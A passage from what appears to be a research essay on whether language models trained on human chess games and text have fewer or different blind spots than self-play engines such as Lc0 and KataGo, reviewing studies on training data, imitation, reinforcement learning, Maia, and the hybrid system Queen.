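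But few of these positions recur. In the simulated games of Pleiss and colleagues, the share of positions that a model could have memorized was lowest around move 30. It rose again from about move 49 only because they also counted positions with seven or fewer pieces as memorizable, since endgame tables cover them completely. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports a similar check on a training set from ten million Lichess games. That set contained only 14.7% of the boards in a new sample of games, mostly from the first few moves, and 1.3% of puzzle positions. So coverage can only mean that a model has seen similar positions, which help only if it generalizes from them.

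Developers rarely disclose what chess data they train their models on. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) is an exception. It reports that GPT-4's training data included only chess games with players rated Elo 1800 or higher, so OpenAI selected these games deliberately rather than just collecting them with other web text.

The statement is about GPT-4, so it doesn't establish what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the better player of the two, was trained on. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), OpenAI had not explicitly trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to play chess, as far as the researchers knew.

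A minimum rating of 1800 excludes most players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives an average Lichess rating of 1525, with 10% of players above 2000. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about a fifth of Lichess players are above 1800. OpenAI may have used ratings from another scale, which would change this share.

The filter probably also removed much of the variety. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in samples of a million Lichess games. Moves varied most when player ratings were capped at 1000, less with a cap of 1300, and least with a cap of 1500. If this trend continues, moves vary even less in games between players above 1800. A developer could avoid this with a training set like the one described in *Understanding Reasoning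 from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which is balanced across players' average ratings from 800 to 3000.

Games between strong players can be too uniform for a model to learn the board properly from them. When Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves on two Othello models, the one trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on random legal games handled them.

Human games also probably don't contain many of the positions that defeat engines. People used KataGo to analyse their games for years, and if those games had often included rings under attack, somebody should have noticed that its evaluations were wrong. Rings may be rare in the records because people handle them easily. A player who sees the danger defends in time, the opponent doesn't bother to attack, and the game record shows neither decision. Records also stop when somebody resigns or the players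 agree a draw, so they often leave out how a hopeless-looking position would have ended.

The best defence of the premise relies on text about chess rather than on game records. Books and websites explain fortresses, and a model that understood why White can hold Penrose's puzzle could apply the idea to positions that no game has reached. AlphaZero, which learned from examples, transferred little of what it learned from one Penrose position to the other. But this defence depends on the third premise, that the model can turn what it has read into good moves.

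### Does a language model turn games and text into skill?

A model trained to copy human games can play better than the people who played them. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers of 50 million parameters only on Lichess games between players below a rating limit. The models learned to continue PGN text one character at a time, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. With a limit of 1000 or 1300, they reached a rating of roughly 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 did no better than the strongest players in its training data.

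Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose that *k* players contribute equally to the training data, and that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). A model that imitates them perfectly learns their average:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Zhang and colleagues prove for this simplified setting that the model can't outperform the best of the players if the software picks moves with these probabilities. The model can outperform the best player at a temperature near zero, where the software always picks the most likely move.

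For example, suppose that 40 of 100 players find the right move in some position, and the other 60 split evenly among six mistakes. A model that chooses each move as often as the players do will be right 40% of the time, but one that always chooses the most popular move will be right every time, because only ten players made each mistake.

Now suppose that all 60 make the same mistake. That mistake is then the most popular move, and at low temperature the model plays it every time, which is worse than the average player does. Voting removes errors only when they differ from player to player, so an error that most players share remains. If a shared error affects a whole class of positions, the model has learned a human blind spot.

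The experiment fits this account. For the model with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its winning chances per move improved by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues say the effect gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

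Maia shows the same gain. It always plays the move it predicts a person of a given strength would be most likely to play. The version for players rated around 1100 had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022).

Some human errors depend on the position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took positions that hundreds of people had faced and trained a network to predict whether a large share of those players would make a mistake. It predicted this better than simpler methods did, which would be impossible if players made mistakes at random. So voting can't be relied on to remove every error, though the result doesn't show how many it might leave.

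All these networks were trained only on chess. The closest thing to a controlled test for a general language model compares RedPajama-3B, which has three billion parameters, with ChessGPT, a version that another team trained further on chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites. Tang tested both on checkmate puzzles, along with a network of 25 million parameters trained only on positions and their best moves.

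| Model | Legal moves | Best move found |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-3B | 19.3% | 1.2% |
| ChessGPT (base version) | 83.7% | 27.9% |
| Network trained only on positions and best moves | 99.5% | 84.6% |

Training on chess text and human games greatly improved a language model's results on checkmate puzzles, which supports the premise that such training helps. But a network less than a hundredth the size did three times as well after training on correct answers, so human games and commentary are an inefficient way to learn good moves, at least for these puzzles.

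Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tried to improve general models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position in FEN notation and listed the legal moves. In one version, only the best move earned a reward. In the other, each move's reward was the chance of winning that a strong chess network gave it.

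The graded reward usually worked better, but all the models stopped improving once they solved 25–30% of puzzles. Showing two of them 1,000 worked examples from o3 beforehand made their reasoning longer and more thorough but didn't get them past this level, and the Llama model got worse.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included too little chess before reinforcement learning. To check this, they tested the models before that stage. They gave each model a position in FEN notation and one to five moves, then asked for the resulting position. Every model scored 0%. When the models had to choose the better of two moves, the best score was 53.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

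The 0% score is probably too harsh, because only an exact FEN counted as correct. Some scores on the choice between two moves were far below chance, so formatting errors must have contributed too. Hwang and colleagues didn't test their explanation by giving a model more chess text first, and small model size could also explain the ceiling.

But a figure they cite supports their explanation. They compare their models with a score of 66.5% for a model rated about 1800. This is apparently the result for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which is itself a general language model. It did far better than their models without any chess-specific reinforcement that we know of. General language models can therefore learn useful chess from text, but a broad training set doesn't guarantee that they do, because it can cover many subjects and still contain very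 little chess.

### What each kind of system gets wrong

The figures below are from this and earlier sections. "Open" marks a result for which there is no known measurement.

| Type of error | General language model | Self-play engine | Can one compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | GPT-5 at moderate effort: none in book positions, 12.4% on random boards | None in play. Raw network without its filter: open | No, because only the engine has a filter |
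| Lost state | Doubao reproduced 1 of 100 positions without a board | Doesn't arise, because the program keeps the board | No |
| Tactical blunders | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct failed 33.5% of Lichess puzzles | Lc0 failed 0.4% with search | Yes, same puzzles |
| Unfamiliar positions | GPT-5 at moderate effort: 9 centipawns lost per legal move in book positions, 186 on random boards | Lc0: 4 and 54 | Mostly, same positions |
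| Inconsistency | Colour swap shifted 18–53% of evaluations by more than 300 centipawns | Lc0: a similar shift in fewer than 0.01% | Only roughly, different positions |
| Adversarial weakness | Open. Small models trained only on chess made illegal moves under attack | KataGo lost over 97% of its games to an adversary. An adversary trained against Lc0 at chess: open | No |

The engine does better in every row that has figures for both kinds of system. This doesn't refute the argument from breadth. The table mostly measures how many errors a system makes, not how far it drops below its own usual strength, so a weak player with no blind spots would do badly in nearly every row.

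The row about adversaries matters most for the argument but has the least evidence, because nobody appears to have attacked a language model as hard as people have attacked KataGo.

### What differs besides the training data

Even a complete table would not isolate the effect of training data, because language models and engines also differ in search, input format, filtering of illegal moves, playing strength and training objective. A stronger player usually makes fewer errors of every kind, whatever it learned from. An engine's training rewards winning, while a language model learns to predict text, including records of bad moves.

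*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports ratings against Lichess bots that give an idea of how much search contributes. Lc0 was rated 2620 with 400 search simulations per move and 2224 without search, when it played the move its policy network ranked highest. The language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was rated 1755. Search therefore accounts for about 400 of the 865 points between the language model and the full engine. The other 470 or so must come from the remaining differences between them, of which training data is only one.

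Without search, the language model solved 66.5% of the puzzles, more than the 56.1% solved by AlphaZero's policy network. AlphaZero's value network, which judges positions instead of proposing moves, solved 82.0%, and each of Lc0's two networks solved more than 88%. The puzzles come from games played on Lichess, which may help a model that has read human games.

Several other systems share more features with one side or the other, so comparisons between them leave fewer explanations open.

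| System | Positions from | Learns to predict | Search | Input | Legal-move filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | Text, including human games | The next token | None, or reasoning in text | Text | No |
| Models of Zhang and colleagues | Human games below a rating limit | The next character | None | Move list | No |
| Maia | Human games | The human player's move | None | Grid | Yes |
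| Network in *Amortized Planning* | Human games | Stockfish's winning chances for each move | None | FEN | Yes |
| Lc0 | Self-play | The search's preferred moves and the result | Yes | Grid | Yes |

### Maia, an engine design trained on human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia on AlphaZero's network design but trained it on human games instead of self-play. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. They report that 12 million self-play games are enough to take Lc0 from random moves to a rating of about 3000. Maia used as many games and a similar network, but it plays at amateur level, so the variety in human games is not enough by itself to produce a strong player. Most of the gap probably comes from Maia's objective, which is to copy the human's move even when it is bad, and from its lack of search.

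Maia's choices also resemble those of human players. Its versions predicted the move a person had played in 46% to 53% of positions, while the best version of Lc0 reached 46%. Maia also predicted better than Lc0 when the person's move was a blunder. Even the Maia versions for players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions. The strongest Lc0 version that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested agreed with those two versions in 57% and 63% of positions.

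Maia's ability to predict human blunders is decent evidence that training on human games changes which errors a network makes. It's weaker evidence about blind spots, because predicting individual blunders doesn't show that they cluster in a class of positions. If they do, Maia should have the same blind spots as the people it copies. Testing Maia and Lc0 on fortresses would help, but Lc0 would have to play without search, and its greater strength would still complicate the comparison.

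### Human positions with an engine's answers

The main network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* was trained on positions from ten million human games, but Stockfish supplied the winning chances after every legal move. This gave 15.3 billion training examples. The network has 270 million parameters and plays the legal move it scores highest.

In a tournament between programs, the network trained on human positions with Stockfish's evaluations was rated 2299. Lc0 without search was rated 2292 with its policy network and 2418 with its value network. A network that learned from human positions can therefore play about as well without search as one that learned from self-play. This supports the argument from breadth much better than Maia's result does, because it shows that human games contain enough variety for strong play. But the network learned its good moves from Stockfish,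 so nobody could build it from human games and commentary alone.

The network also had two weaknesses unrelated to the range of its training positions. It couldn't detect that a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw, because its only input was a FEN, which doesn't record earlier positions. It also had trouble finishing games that it was winning easily. The training data gave every forced mate the same value of 100%, so the network wasn't trained to prefer a mate in three moves to one in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans until it no longer had a win. To reduce these problems, the researchers added a check for repetitions and let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were clearly winning.

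The indecision is close to a blind spot, because it affected a class of positions in which the network should have done very well. More human games wouldn't have fixed it, because the cause was how the researchers labelled the positions. So some of a system's blind spots depend on its input and training targets, regardless of which games it was trained on.

The network had a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, about 600 points higher than against bots. The separate pools of players may explain part of the gap. People also resign lost positions that bots play on, and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The researchers can't rule out that opponents could find weaknesses by playing it repeatedly. Training one adversary against this network and another against Lc0 without search would test the argument from breadth directly, since the two networks are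 about equally strong.

### Queen, a language model with an engine's network inside

Language models can now reach much higher ratings with help from a self-play network. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a Princeton system that combines a small general language model, SmolLM3-3B, with a network from Lc0. The Lc0 network processes the board, and extra layers let the language model use that network's internal activity while writing an explanation and a move.

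The researchers first trained the extra layers to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a file. They then trained the language model on explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In seven further rounds, the model analysed positions, examined what followed its three most promising moves, and trained on the combined explanations. Stockfish filtered out bad moves. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster on Lichess.

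| Version | Rating | First move not a mistake on tactical positions |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Early version without the Lc0 network | Lost all 32 games | 9.7% |
| Early version without the lessons about the board | Lost all 32 games | 1.3% |
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% |

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) says that removing the Lc0 network lowered the rating by 2,183 points, from 2697 to 514. But 2697 is the rating of the finished Queen, and the researchers removed the network from an early version rated 1782. The 514 is a placeholder for a model that lost every game, not a measured rating. Nobody knows how Queen would have turned out after seven more rounds without the Lc0 network.

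The table still shows that the early version needed the Lc0 network. Without it, the language model got a plain list of the pieces and their squares, which gave it all the information about the board but not the chess knowledge that the network had learned from self-play. According to Novaknown, that network alone has a rating of 2987. But the early version also needed the lessons about the board, since it also lost every game when it had skipped them.

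The rating of 2697 is uncertain. Queen played only 32 games, which leaves a margin of error of about 120 points even against equal opponents. All its opponents were programs, including two that used Lc0 networks, and Bhaskar and colleagues calibrated the rating scale to the known strength of Lc0 networks.

Queen is poor evidence that broader training gives fewer blind spots, because much of its skill came from self-play. It might have inherited Lc0's blind spots. On 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from the Lc0 network 53.8% of the time, so it doesn't just copy that network. But because those moves were about equally good, the result doesn't show whether the two make the same mistakes. Testing both on fortresses would show whether Queen's language side corrects any of Lc0's errors.

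The language side also adds some errors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored Queen's use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for itself. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that some explanations mention tactics that aren't on the board, and that further training rounds preserve these errors. Sol isn't an impartial judge because it also scored itself, but Queen's weakness is plausible because it learned from its own explanations.

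### Different blind spots, or just weak play?

If the argument from breadth fails, language models may have different blind spots from engines, or they may be so weak at chess that the term doesn't apply to them.

The second description fits older models better. GPT-3.5 played terribly even in well-known openings, so its failures weren't drops from a usually good level of play. The same is true of the many models that can't finish a game without forfeiting.

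The best general language models now play chess well enough that a blind spot would be noticeable. In tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rating of 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, both at high reasoning effort. A move counted as a mistake if it lost at least 10% of the expected score. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini's first move avoided a mistake 89.0% of the time and Sol's 86.8%. A drop to 40% in some class of positions would be obvious.

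Candidates for such classes already include random boards with the king in check, boards after a half turn, and atomic-chess positions where the usual best move loses. The failures there seem to come from reading a board as text and from habits learned from ordinary chess. Self-play engines have different known blind spots, namely rings, fortresses and perhaps parity.

The evidence shows that language models have some blind spots that engines lack. It doesn't show that they avoid the engines' blind spots, which would have to be true for the breadth of their training to give them fewer overall. A language model that plays at a 2200 level could misjudge fortresses as badly as Lc0 does and also misread rotated boards.

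Testing this requires players of similar strength. Lc0's policy network, playing without search, is rated 2224 against bots, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201, although the two ratings come from different pools. Both could play the same ordinary positions and the same fortresses, and the test would compare how much worse each one plays in the fortresses. The fortresses would have to be new, because the solution to Penrose's puzzle was probably in the language model's training data, and the model could repeat it without being able to recognize other locked positions.
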